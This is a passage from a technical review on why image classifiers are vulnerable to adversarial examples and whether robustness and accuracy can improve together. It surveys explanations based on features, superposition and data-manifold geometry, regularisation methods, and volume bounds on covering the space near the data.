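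The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. The errors are farthest from typical points when they form a single cap around one pole. But even a cap with only 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where most of the points are.

Some errors remained because training minimises the average loss. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, so they could check each of its 500 axes. With unlimited data, it separated the spheres perfectly. With a million training points, most of the axes were wrong, but the mistakes on different axes cancelled out for typical points, so the estimated error rate was still far below one in a billion. Even when they started from a perfect solution, further training on the limited data lowered the average loss and introduced adversarial examples.

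Adversarial errors can therefore occur on the manifold. But the geometry of the spheres is almost the opposite of that of photographs. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, while the CIFAR-10 manifold has perhaps 20 in a space of 3,072. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack on the ReLU network found no errors.

Gilmer and colleagues also found that their bound doesn't explain the errors on MNIST, where the data vary much more in some directions than in others. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits and is 6.59 away from a digit on average, whereas an actual network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away on average. So MNIST classifiers could become much more robust without making fewer mistakes on ordinary test digits.

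### Perturbations that teach

Both experiments treat the errors as flaws in what the network has learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them come from patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if

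$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

A feature that correlates with the label is non-robust if an attack can remove that correlation, meaning that $\mathbb{E}\,[\min_\delta\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)]$ is no longer positive. Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not a person can see it.

To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. In one version, the new label depended only on the original class, so that every cat, for example, was labelled "dog". To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

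A network that learned from the visible shapes would classify every cat as a dog and score close to zero. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the perturbations, so the faint pattern that made the first network classify an image as a dog also occurs in natural photographs of dogs.

In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness, which suggests that vulnerability depends partly on the data. The effect may be small, since Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

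The relabelling experiment has also drawn objections. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that faint robust cues in the perturbations can account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy when the new labels are random. This matters less when the labels are shifted, because the much stronger visible cues then point to the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are useful in general, since Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained with labels.

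### Perturbations that don't teach

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes adversarial examples that contain no features useful for classifying ordinary images. The attack pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten similar networks, trained from different random starts, on the correct one. It succeeded 98.6% of the time on the targeted network, but the same images worked on a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For an ordinary attack, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

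Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels. A new network trained on ordinary adversarial examples gave the true label for 23.7% of natural images. One trained on the non-transferring examples gave the true label for 2.5% and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible shapes. Nakkiran describes the gradient as having an on-manifold part, which contains features of the target class, and an off-manifold part, which is essentially random. Ordinary attacks use both parts, while the non-transferring attack is designed to use only the off-manifold part.

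Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data don't require it. Each image was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on this task. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel made it misclassify almost all test images.

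In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features are one source of vulnerability, and that this source would remain even if the bugs were fixed.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. They trained four more networks of the same type and compared these networks' average output on an image before and after the attack. They took a perturbation to exploit a quirk of the attacked network if this average hardly changed, and to manipulate a shared feature if it changed as much as it does between natural images of two classes. On CIFAR-10, many of the successful small attacks exploited quirks, while larger ones mostly used features. Adversarial training protected well against attacks that exploit quirks, but failed once perturbations were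 large enough to change features, at about 32/255.

The two kinds also react differently to small rotations, crops and colour changes. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after such changes. Examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

### Interference between features

A more recent explanation is that adversarial errors come from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent 100 features if their directions overlap slightly. These overlaps cause little confusion on natural images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising each of those by only 0.1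 adds $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the target's reading.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced this packing, which is known as superposition.

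Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ImageNet classifiers is indirect, because nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a large network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's internal signals down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the signals of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Images altered by gradient attacks with many steps also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did.

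Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which they could recompute the true label after each attack. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input with a matrix $W_e$ and scores class $k$ with a vector $w_k$. The best attack from class $j$ to class $k$ is then

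$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The perturbations that gradient attacks found were close to this direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, it did not use superposition, and all 1,000 attacks failed.

The results on photographs are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between class vectors to predict the side effects of an attack, such as a truck-to-car attack that also raises the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, predicted and actual side effects had a correlation of 0.89 when the network compressed its signal into two numbers before the final layer. With ten numbers for the ten classes, the correlation was only 0.16. The correlation rose again under strong weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation, because the network then used fewer dimensions. The same penalty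 that removes leftover starting weights may therefore increase interference. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

### Other recent explanations

Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial errors to the size of the region that a network assigns to each class, called the class's perceptual manifold. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this manifold had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072, so almost any image is close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. Even in the most robust network, though, the manifolds had about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images by the same measure. Salvatore and colleagues argue that leaving the data manifold can't fully explain adversarial errors, because Stutz and colleagues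 had found adversarial examples on it. But the evidence from the 18 networks is a correlation, and adversarial training could produce both the robustness and the lower dimension.

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, attribute adversarial errors to training all layers together. When they instead trained one layer at a time, keeping each class compact and well separated from the others, accuracy fell more slowly under attack. Their main tests used MNIST and shrunken greyscale CIFAR-10 images with one-step attacks and random noise, so it is unclear whether the networks would withstand stronger attacks. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists more than half a dozen earlier explanations and proposes another, based on the directions that a network's intermediate layers amplify least.

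### Where the errors lie and why they occur

Many of these accounts are compatible, because some describe where an attacked image lies and others describe why the network misclassifies it. A cat photograph with a faint dog pattern can be off the manifold even if the pattern is common in photographs of dogs, because no natural photograph combines the two. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that attacks exploiting superposition will generally leave the manifold, since natural images don't activate features in the combinations that cause the most interference.

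The definition of a non-robust feature blurs the distinction further. In the two-input example, adding $1000x_2$ to the useful feature $x_1$ doesn't change its value on natural inputs but makes it fragile off the manifold. The result meets the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though its fragility has nothing to do with the data. Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous for this reason. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the definition allows such combinations, but reply that networks trained on them wouldn't have generalised to natural images as theirs did.

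The relabelling experiment can therefore distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a classifier with weights (2, 5) labels a cat at (1, 0) and a truck at (−1, 0). The shortest successful attacks move them to about (0.86, −0.35) and (−0.86, 0.35). If we swap the labels on these points and train a new classifier on them from zero weights, it learns weights proportional to (−0.86, 0.35). It gets every natural input wrong, because $x_2 = 0$ for those inputs and its weight on $x_1$ has the wrong sign. If adversarial errors came only from leftover weights in normal directions, a network trained on relabelled photographs should fail in the same way. Networks trained on Nakkiran's special adversarial examples did fail this way, but networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples didn't.

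Directions in which the data vary a little, to which Haldar and colleagues attribute slow convergence, fall in between. A new network can learn something from a perturbation along these directions, because natural images contain some information in them.

A second test is whether perturbations transfer to other networks. Leftover starting weights differ from one network to the next, so perturbations that exploit them shouldn't transfer. Perturbations that exploit shared features should. Superposition predicts that perturbations transfer to the extent that two networks arrange their features alike. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced the networks into similar arrangements. Nakkiran measured a transfer rate of 52.1% for ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, which is too high for leftover starting weights alone to explain.

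Squiggles would allow a sharper test, because researchers could split each perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part off it, then run the relabelling experiment with each. If the off-manifold part fools the original network, but a new network trained on examples perturbed this way learns nothing about natural curves, then the original network's undetermined behaviour off the manifold causes the errors. If the perturbations that best fool the original network are also the ones that help a new network learn to classify natural curves, the original is relying on real but faint patterns, and making it ignore them could reduce its accuracy.

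### From drawn curves to photographs

Kindermans and Staats doubt that their results would fully apply to photographs. Their training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet, and a program had labelled every image correctly, whereas an ImageNet photograph may show both a dog and a pile of cherries but have only one label. Earlier researchers had tried noise training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where it worked much less well. ImageNet images also have about 42 times as many input dimensions as the small Squiggles images, and the defence weakened when the number of dimensions increased only fourfold.

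Squiggles may understate the role of non-robust features, because a thin line on a plain background has few subtle cues, whereas photographs are full of textures and backgrounds that predict the class. Kindermans and Staats say their results don't rule such features out, since some errors remained far from the true boundary. They suggest adding faint shortcuts to the curves.

Direct evidence from photographs depends on an approximation of the manifold. Stutz and colleagues measured distances to such an approximation and found that most ordinary adversarial examples lie off it. *GeoDetect* (2026) similarly reports that attacks on ImageNet-style photographs moved the internal representations of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, in directions rarely seen for clean images. This finding concerns representations rather than pixels, and it fits the explanations based on features and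 superposition as well as the one based on leftover weights.

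## Can robustness and accuracy rise together?

If a network relies on faint patterns that really do predict the label, making it ignore them should reduce its accuracy. But if it fails only because training left its behaviour off the manifold undetermined, specifying that behaviour should not make it less accurate. In practice, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is about six percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary networks. Researchers disagree about whether this gap is unavoidable or a weakness of current methods.

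### A toy problem with an unavoidable trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some trade-offs are unavoidable. In their toy problem, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and an input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with a fixed probability, say 90%. Each weak feature is a normal variable with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

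With 100 weak features and $\eta = 0.3$, one feature points to the right class only 62% of the time, but their average does so 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.6 can shift the weak features' mean from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$, so that they look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature still points to the right class 90% of the time, because a change of 0.6 can't turn 1 into −1.

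Now compare attacked inputs of class +1 with natural inputs of class −1. Their weak features have the same distribution. The strong feature is +1 in 90% of the attacked inputs and in 10% of the natural ones. Whatever region a classifier labels "+1", the attacked inputs therefore land in it at most nine times as often as the natural ones do. Landing there is a correct answer for the attacked inputs and an error for the natural ones, so

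$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; 9 \times \text{error rate on natural inputs}$$

A classifier with 1% error can have a robust accuracy of at most 9%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 90% on both standard and robust accuracy.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz and colleagues object that this attack changes the true label. In the example, the attacked weak features favour class −1 by odds of about $e^{18}$ to 1. Even when the strong feature is +1, class −1 is about seven million times as likely as class +1. A classifier based on the true data distribution would predict −1, which would be correct by their definition. They acknowledge that a different definition of an adversarial example could change the conclusion.

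The objection is weaker for photographs, because a person usually judges the true label and may not notice a faint change in every pixel. A pattern can be strong statistical evidence of the label and still be invisible to that person. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that photographs contain such patterns, so a classifier that must ignore them loses predictive information.

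But the weak features in the toy problem vary freely, so the attack stays within the region that natural inputs occupy. The argument therefore doesn't apply to directions in which natural images don't vary at all, which a classifier can ignore without losing information.

### Varying only the amount of data

Researchers had also found a trade-off by comparing different ImageNet classifiers, but these differed in architecture and training too. Stutz and colleagues kept the design fixed and varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, training five small convolutional networks at each size. They used four datasets: FONTS, their synthetic set of letters; EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits; Fashion-MNIST; and CelebA, where the task was to tell male from female faces. They knew the exact manifold only for FONTS and approximated it with learned generators for the others.

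They attacked each network in two ways. The ordinary attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3, and the on-manifold attack changed each number in the image's code by up to 0.3. For each attack, they measured the share of correctly classified test images that the attack made the network misclassify.

To find out where ordinary adversarial examples lie, they searched for the nearest point on the manifold to each one. On FONTS this was almost always the original image, which means that the perturbation had left the manifold nearly at right angles. The rougher approximation for EMNIST gave the same result. They explain it by the flatness of the loss on the manifold. If a well-trained network has the same low loss at all natural images near $x$, then for every tangent direction $v$

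$$\nabla_x L \cdot v = 0$$

The gradient can then only point straight off the manifold, and the attack follows the gradient.

The nearly right angle shows that attacks don't need natural variation, but not that they avoid it, because a random step would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. FONTS images have 784 pixels, and the search allowed six kinds of movement along the manifold (two of position, two of shear, one of scale and one of rotation), so a random step would have less than 1% of its squared length in those six directions.

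As the networks were trained on more images, their test error and the on-manifold attack's success rate fell together, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST. The link was looser on Fashion-MNIST, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to the generator's images not being close enough to real ones. They conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, because an on-manifold adversarial example is a possible natural image that the network gets wrong. Test accuracy doesn't fully measure this robustness, though, since Gilmer and colleagues' network had errors close to typical points on the spheres despite a perfect test score.

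The success rate of the ordinary attack hardly depended on accuracy, except in networks with adversarial training. More data made the networks more accurate but left them about as easy to fool. In one set of tests, with fully connected networks, almost every attack succeeded regardless of the network's accuracy, so the tests couldn't have detected a small difference in robustness. But attacks limited by straight-line distance succeeded less often, and their success rate was also roughly constant across accuracy levels.

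### One kind of training for each goal

Stutz and colleagues then moved adversarial training onto the manifold. With $z_n$ for the code of training image $n$ and $\mathrm{dec}$ for the generator that turns codes into images, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{n} \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\theta,\ \mathrm{dec}(z_n + \zeta),\ y_n\big)$$

where $\eta$ now limits the change to the code. The network trains on the hardest natural variant of each image instead of the hardest pixel pattern. On FONTS this clearly raised accuracy, above all when there were few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the generators were worse. On Fashion-MNIST, Stutz and colleagues recovered it without any generator by searching for the worst combination of shift, shear, scaling and rotation, which helped more than applying such changes at random.

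This works only if each altered image still matches its label. When a single generator for all classes replaced the separate generators, some altered images crossed into another class, and accuracy fell slightly below that of ordinary training.

On-manifold adversarial training didn't make the networks harder to fool with ordinary attacks. Ordinary adversarial training did, but it usually made them less accurate than normal training with the same number of images. On FONTS, it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the same accuracy. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the network having to learn to resist seemingly random noise patterns on top of the actual task. When they combined the two methods, the networks were more accurate but less robust than with ordinary adversarial training alone.

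In these experiments, accuracy came from the part of training that stayed on the manifold, and robustness came from the part that left it. This is the main difficulty with expecting a single off-manifold rule to improve both. The off-manifold part also used up data. Extra data can make up for this, which is why Stutz and colleagues think a network can be both accurate and robust, but ordinary training could use the extra images too.

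Rules for how a classifier behaves off the data manifold can raise accuracy in other settings, as MixUp and the normal penalty of Yu and colleagues did, but there is no evidence that either method protects against a strong attack.

### Flat loss

Another property that researchers associate with generalisation is a flat loss, meaning one that changes little when someone slightly alters the network's weights. It would be convenient if flatness also brought robustness, but the two-input example shows why it needn't. With $p$ for the predicted probability of "cat", the curvature of the loss with respect to weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ is

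$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} = p\,(1-p)\,x_i x_j$$

Since $x_2 = 0$ in all the data, every entry that involves $w_2$ is zero. With $w_1 = 2$, the loss is as flat at $w_2 = 5$ as at $w_2 = 0$, but the cat at (1, 0) is 0.37 from the boundary when $w_2 = 5$ and 1 from it when $w_2 = 0$. The loss is therefore flattest in the $w_2$ direction, the same direction that makes the classifier fragile. A paper presented in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, also found that flatness does not guarantee robustness.

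### What an ideal classifier would ignore

The trade-off between robustness and accuracy looks different if there is an ideal amount of robustness. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, start from the Bayes-optimal classifier, which applies Bayes' rule to the exact distribution of each class. This classifier is undefined off the data manifold, because every class has zero density there and the rule divides zero by zero. They therefore add a little noise to the data, as a diffusion model does, so that each class has some density everywhere.

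In the two-input example, let $q_{\text{cat}}(x_1)$ and $q_{\text{truck}}(x_1)$ be the densities of two equally common classes along the data line, and let noise with density $n(x_2)$ move both off it. Then

$$p(\text{cat} \mid x) = \frac{q_{\text{cat}}(x_1)\,n(x_2)}{q_{\text{cat}}(x_1)\,n(x_2) + q_{\text{truck}}(x_1)\,n(x_2)} = \frac{q_{\text{cat}}(x_1)}{q_{\text{cat}}(x_1)+q_{\text{truck}}(x_1)}$$

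The noise cancels, so the best classifier ignores $x_2$. This depends on both classes having the same noise. If trucks had more noise than cats, the best classifier would label a point far enough from the line a truck. In the general argument, the gradient of the ideal classifier is a combination of the gradients of the class densities, which run along the manifold, so a small step off the manifold leaves the output unchanged.

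The ideal classifier also ignores some movement along the manifold. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same backgrounds, the background carries no information about the class, and changing it produces another natural photograph. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part of the image the signal and the rest the distractor. To test this, they added a letter A, unrelated to the label, to MNIST digits. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

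### Three regimes

To compare real networks with this ideal, Srinivas and colleagues measured how much of a network's sensitivity lies off the manifold. With $u$ for a random noise vector and $u_{\text{off}}$ for its normal part, their ratio is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}$$

For very small noise, this ratio equals the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. A linear score with weights (2, 5) has a ratio of 25/29, or about 0.86, and one with weights (2, 0) has a ratio of zero.

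They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including adversarial training, training with random noise, and a penalty on the size of the gradient, each at many strengths. They estimated the tangent directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Then they moved test images by a fixed amount along the manifold or off it and recorded how far the class probabilities changed. All the methods produced the same sequence as their strength increased:

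| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Higher than along it at first, then falling | Roughly constant | High |
| Bayes-aligned | Lower than along it | Roughly constant | Still high |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Drops steeply |

None of these methods distinguishes between normal and tangent directions, so it is surprising that they reduce off-manifold sensitivity first. Srinivas and colleagues explain it with the gradient penalty, which splits into two parts:

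$$L + \lambda\|\nabla f\|^2 = \underbrace{L + \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2}_{\text{in conflict}} + \underbrace{\lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}_{\text{no conflict}}$$

A classifier's output has to change along the data manifold to tell cats from trucks, so lowering the on-manifold gradient eventually raises the classification loss. The network can lower its off-manifold gradient without raising that loss. This argument is not a rigorous proof that training works this way.

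On this account, robustness training lowers accuracy only once it suppresses the classifier's sensitivity to changes that matter, and a classifier shouldn't be more robust than the Bayes-optimal one. This fits the finding of Tramèr and colleagues that robust networks ignore changes that alter what people see. It also reconciles the toy problem with the hope of gaining robustness without losing accuracy, because the weak features in that problem are part of the signal.

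Srinivas and colleagues measured sensitivity to random noise, which is a far weaker test than an adversarial attack, so a network in the middle regime may still be easy to fool. The middle regime also doesn't necessarily raise accuracy, though it preserves it. For robustness and accuracy to rise together, the off-manifold rule would have to help the network classify new natural images as well.

### Steering noise and penalties by the manifold

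If on-manifold changes help accuracy and off-manifold changes help robustness, methods that treat the two differently should do better than methods that don't. In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) used noise to test the accuracy part of this idea. They trained small networks to predict a number at each point of six curved surfaces in three dimensions, most with 200 training points. Ordinary noise around a training point penalises the network's whole gradient there, while noise confined to the tangent plane penalises only the tangent part. They also tried noise that follows the surface as it bends.

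The choice of noise made a clear difference on only one surface, the Swiss roll. Ordinary noise left the error there unchanged, tangent noise cut it to 62% of its value without noise, and the two kinds of noise that follow the surface cut it to 46% and 47%. A plausible reason is that ordinary noise pushes points on a rolled-up sheet towards the next layer, where the right answer is different. On the other five surfaces the differences were within the error bars. Jacobsen and colleagues use "robustness" to mean that the results depend less on the chosen noise level. They ran no attacks, so the study supports only the claim that staying on the manifold improves accuracy.

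A method called TASER approaches the matter from the other side and penalises steepness off the manifold. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, use the score $s_p(x) = \nabla \log p(x)$, the direction in which the data density rises fastest. (This is unrelated to a classifier's class scores.) Near a thin manifold, the score points mostly straight back towards it. Their penalty is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta f(x) + s_p(x)\cdot\nabla f(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

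where $f$ is an output of the network, such as the probability of its chosen class, and $\Delta f$ measures its curvature. For a linear output with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and normally distributed data with a spread of 1 along $x_1$ and 0.1 along $x_2$, the expectation works out as $w_1^2 + 100\,w_2^2$. The direction in which the data barely vary gets a hundred times the penalty, and nobody has to estimate a tangent plane. But the method needs a good estimate of the score, which for images comes from a separately trained network.

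On points near a sphere in 80 dimensions, a simpler version of TASER cut the average normal gradient from 0.827 to 0.055 and left the tangent gradient almost unchanged. On images, Kozyra and Reinert compared TASER with two alternatives, a penalty on the gradient in all directions and an adapted version of Yu and colleagues' tangent-normal regularisation. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean images and on images with common corruptions such as noise.

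| Added penalty | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | MNIST, clean | MNIST, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.30 | 73.36 | 99.08 | 78.84 |
| All directions equally | 92.03 | 81.39 | 99.24 | 84.05 |
| Tangent-normal | 92.98 | 81.05 | 99.24 | 85.49 |
| TASER | 92.21 | 81.78 | 99.26 | 86.45 |
| TASER and all directions | 91.68 | 82.87 | 99.21 | 84.46 |

All four penalties improved both accuracy and resistance to corruption over training without a penalty, so the two can rise together. But most of the gain doesn't require knowledge of the manifold. On CIFAR-10, TASER beat the penalty that treats all directions equally by only 0.2 points on clean images and 0.4 on corrupted ones. Its advantage on corrupted MNIST digits was larger, at 2.4 points, and disappeared when Kozyra and Reinert rotated the estimated score by 90 degrees, though they tested this in only one training run. The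 networks were also small, and their starting accuracy was well below that of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers.

Robustness to corruptions is different from robustness to adversarial attacks. When Kozyra and Reinert added TASER to an ordinary ResNet-18, without adversarial training or augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images), its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 10.6%, but its clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 70.9%. Off-manifold smoothness alone therefore made the model slightly more robust but considerably less accurate on clean images.

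### Adding manifold rules to adversarial training

Adding such a rule to adversarial training is a stricter test of whether it helps. Kozyra and Reinert added TASER to five adversarial training methods without augmentation. Average accuracy under two attacks rose by 6.3 points, while clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Both measures rose for only one of the five methods, and neither gain was clearly larger than the margin of error.

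Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, changed the adversarial training itself. They looked at training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can flip with a change of only 0.8/255. Shrinking the training perturbation for these borderline images hardly affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy, but shrinking it for all the other images badly damaged robustness. This suggests that training on borderline images with the full radius of 8/255 lowers accuracy and adds little robustness.

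The method therefore uses a small fixed radius for borderline images and adds an interpolation rule. The rule takes two augmented versions of an image, attacks both, and blends the results. The network's output on this blend should match its outputs on the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions. Unlike MixUp, the rule blends two views of one image, so the blend is unlikely to resemble another class.

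Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, study unbalanced data, where the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Their attack maximises the usual loss minus a penalty for leaving the manifold of the image's class. They measure this departure in the network's features rather than pixels, using a small generator for each class. A second component evenly spaces the directions that represent the classes, so that the common classes don't crowd out the rare ones.

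The table shows accuracy in percent before and after each change, with AutoAttack perturbations limited to 8/255. For the unbalanced data, the figures are averages over classes, because common classes dominate the overall accuracy.

| Change | Starting point | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | TRADES on CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 67.2 to 65.9 | 22.0 to 29.4 |
| TASER | TRADES on CIFAR-10, mirroring and cropping | 74.1 to 61.9 | 34.4 to 25.7 |
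| Mirroring and cropping | TRADES on CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 67.2 to 74.1 | 22.0 to 34.4 |
| Robust Alignment | ReBAT on CIFAR-10 | 82.09 to 82.76 | 50.72 to 51.65 |
| Robust Alignment | ReBAT on CIFAR-100 | 56.13 to 56.92 | 27.60 to 28.08 |
| Manifold constraint only | Unbalanced CIFAR-100 | 40.6 to 42.1 | 17.3 to 19.4 |
| Manifold constraint and even spread | Unbalanced CIFAR-100 | 40.6 to 51.8 | 17.3 to 27.4 |

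TASER's gain depended on a weak baseline. When the training images included mirrored and cropped copies, as they normally do, TASER lowered both robustness and accuracy. This may be because its score model didn't match the augmented images, but Kozyra and Reinert's test doesn't establish that.

Robust Alignment is the only one of the three that improved both measures over a strong recent method on balanced data. That method, ReBAT, is an established form of adversarial training that already averages its weights over the course of training. The gains are all below one point, and Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison. Some rivals also remain more accurate on clean images, including one that reached 84.06% on CIFAR-10 with a robust accuracy of 49.82%. Part of the improvement comes from requiring less robustness around borderline images, which is closer to removing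 an excessive rule than to adding a better one.

The largest gain in both clean and robust accuracy is harder to interpret. In Xian and colleagues' experiments, the manifold constraint alone raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.1, while the even spread alone raised them by 4.7 and 4.5. Using both raised them by 11.2 and 10.1, well above the sum of the separate gains, and it isn't clear why. The final robust accuracy of 27.4% is also close to the 28.08% that Wang and colleagues reached with a similar network and balanced data, even though most classes in Xian and colleagues' data had far fewer training images. The result needs replication, and it doesn't show what the constraint would do on balanced data.

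Mirroring and cropping improved both accuracy and robustness more than any of the manifold rules did on balanced data. They supply more nearly natural images, and adversarial training then extends each image's correct label to the inputs around it, without any new rule for inputs off the manifold. More data has the same effect on a larger scale. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which builds on training with hundreds of millions of synthetic images, is far ahead of every network in the table on both measures. None of these studies tested whether a manifold rule still helps at that scale.

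## Can so large a space be covered?

A robust classifier has to be right everywhere in the tube around the data manifold. Adversarial training specifies the output only near the training images, and these regions cover almost none of the tube.

### Balls and the tube

In their work on the geometry of adversarial examples, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved an upper limit on the share of the tube that training can reach. Take a manifold $M$ with $k$ dimensions in a $d$-dimensional space, and put a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each of $n$ training examples on it. If $\epsilon$ is small enough that the tube of the same radius doesn't run into itself, then

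$$\frac{\text{volume of the balls}}{\text{volume of the tube}} \;\le\; n \cdot \frac{\pi^{k/2}\,\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d-k}{2}+1\big)}{\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d}{2}+1\big)} \cdot \frac{\epsilon^k}{\mathrm{vol}_k(M)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, and $\mathrm{vol}_k(M)$ is the size of the manifold (length for a curve, area for a surface). The proof compares the volume of the balls with the volume of the tube. The balls together have at most $n$ times the volume of one $d$-dimensional ball. The tube has at least the size of the manifold times the volume of a $(d-k)$-dimensional ball, just as the volume of a cable is its length times its cross-sectional area.

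When $k$ is much smaller than $d$, the middle factor is about $(2\pi/d)^{k/2}$. For CIFAR-10, with $d = 3{,}072$ and $k = 20$, this is $0.00205^{10}$, or about $10^{-27}$. The other factors depend on the number of examples and on the radius relative to the size of the manifold. If the manifold were a 20-dimensional cube with sides as long as the radius, the last factor would be 1. The 50,000 training images would then cover at most $6 \times 10^{-23}$ of the tube, and 300 million synthetic images at most $4 \times 10^{-19}$. With sides ten times the radius, both shares would be $10^{20}$ times smaller.

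The shares are so small because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume is near its outer edge. With 3,052 normal directions, half of the volume is more than 99.97% of the way from the manifold to the edge. A ball of radius $\epsilon$ centred on the manifold reaches a point that far out only if its centre is within about $0.02\epsilon$ of the manifold point closest to it. To cover the tube, the training images would therefore have to be far closer together than $\epsilon$ in all 20 directions along the manifold.

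Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also calculated how many balls it takes to cover the tube. For a flat square with sides of 20, 225 balls of radius 1, centred on a grid, cover the square itself, whatever the dimension $d$ of the surrounding space. Covering the tube of radius 1 around the square takes at least $400d/2\pi$ balls, which is about 190 in three dimensions and 32,000 in 502.

These results are for round balls, but standard training on CIFAR-10 uses cubes, so the figures don't apply exactly. Voronoi cells fill the whole space, but a network still trains on only a few points from each cell.

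### Why adversarial training works anyway

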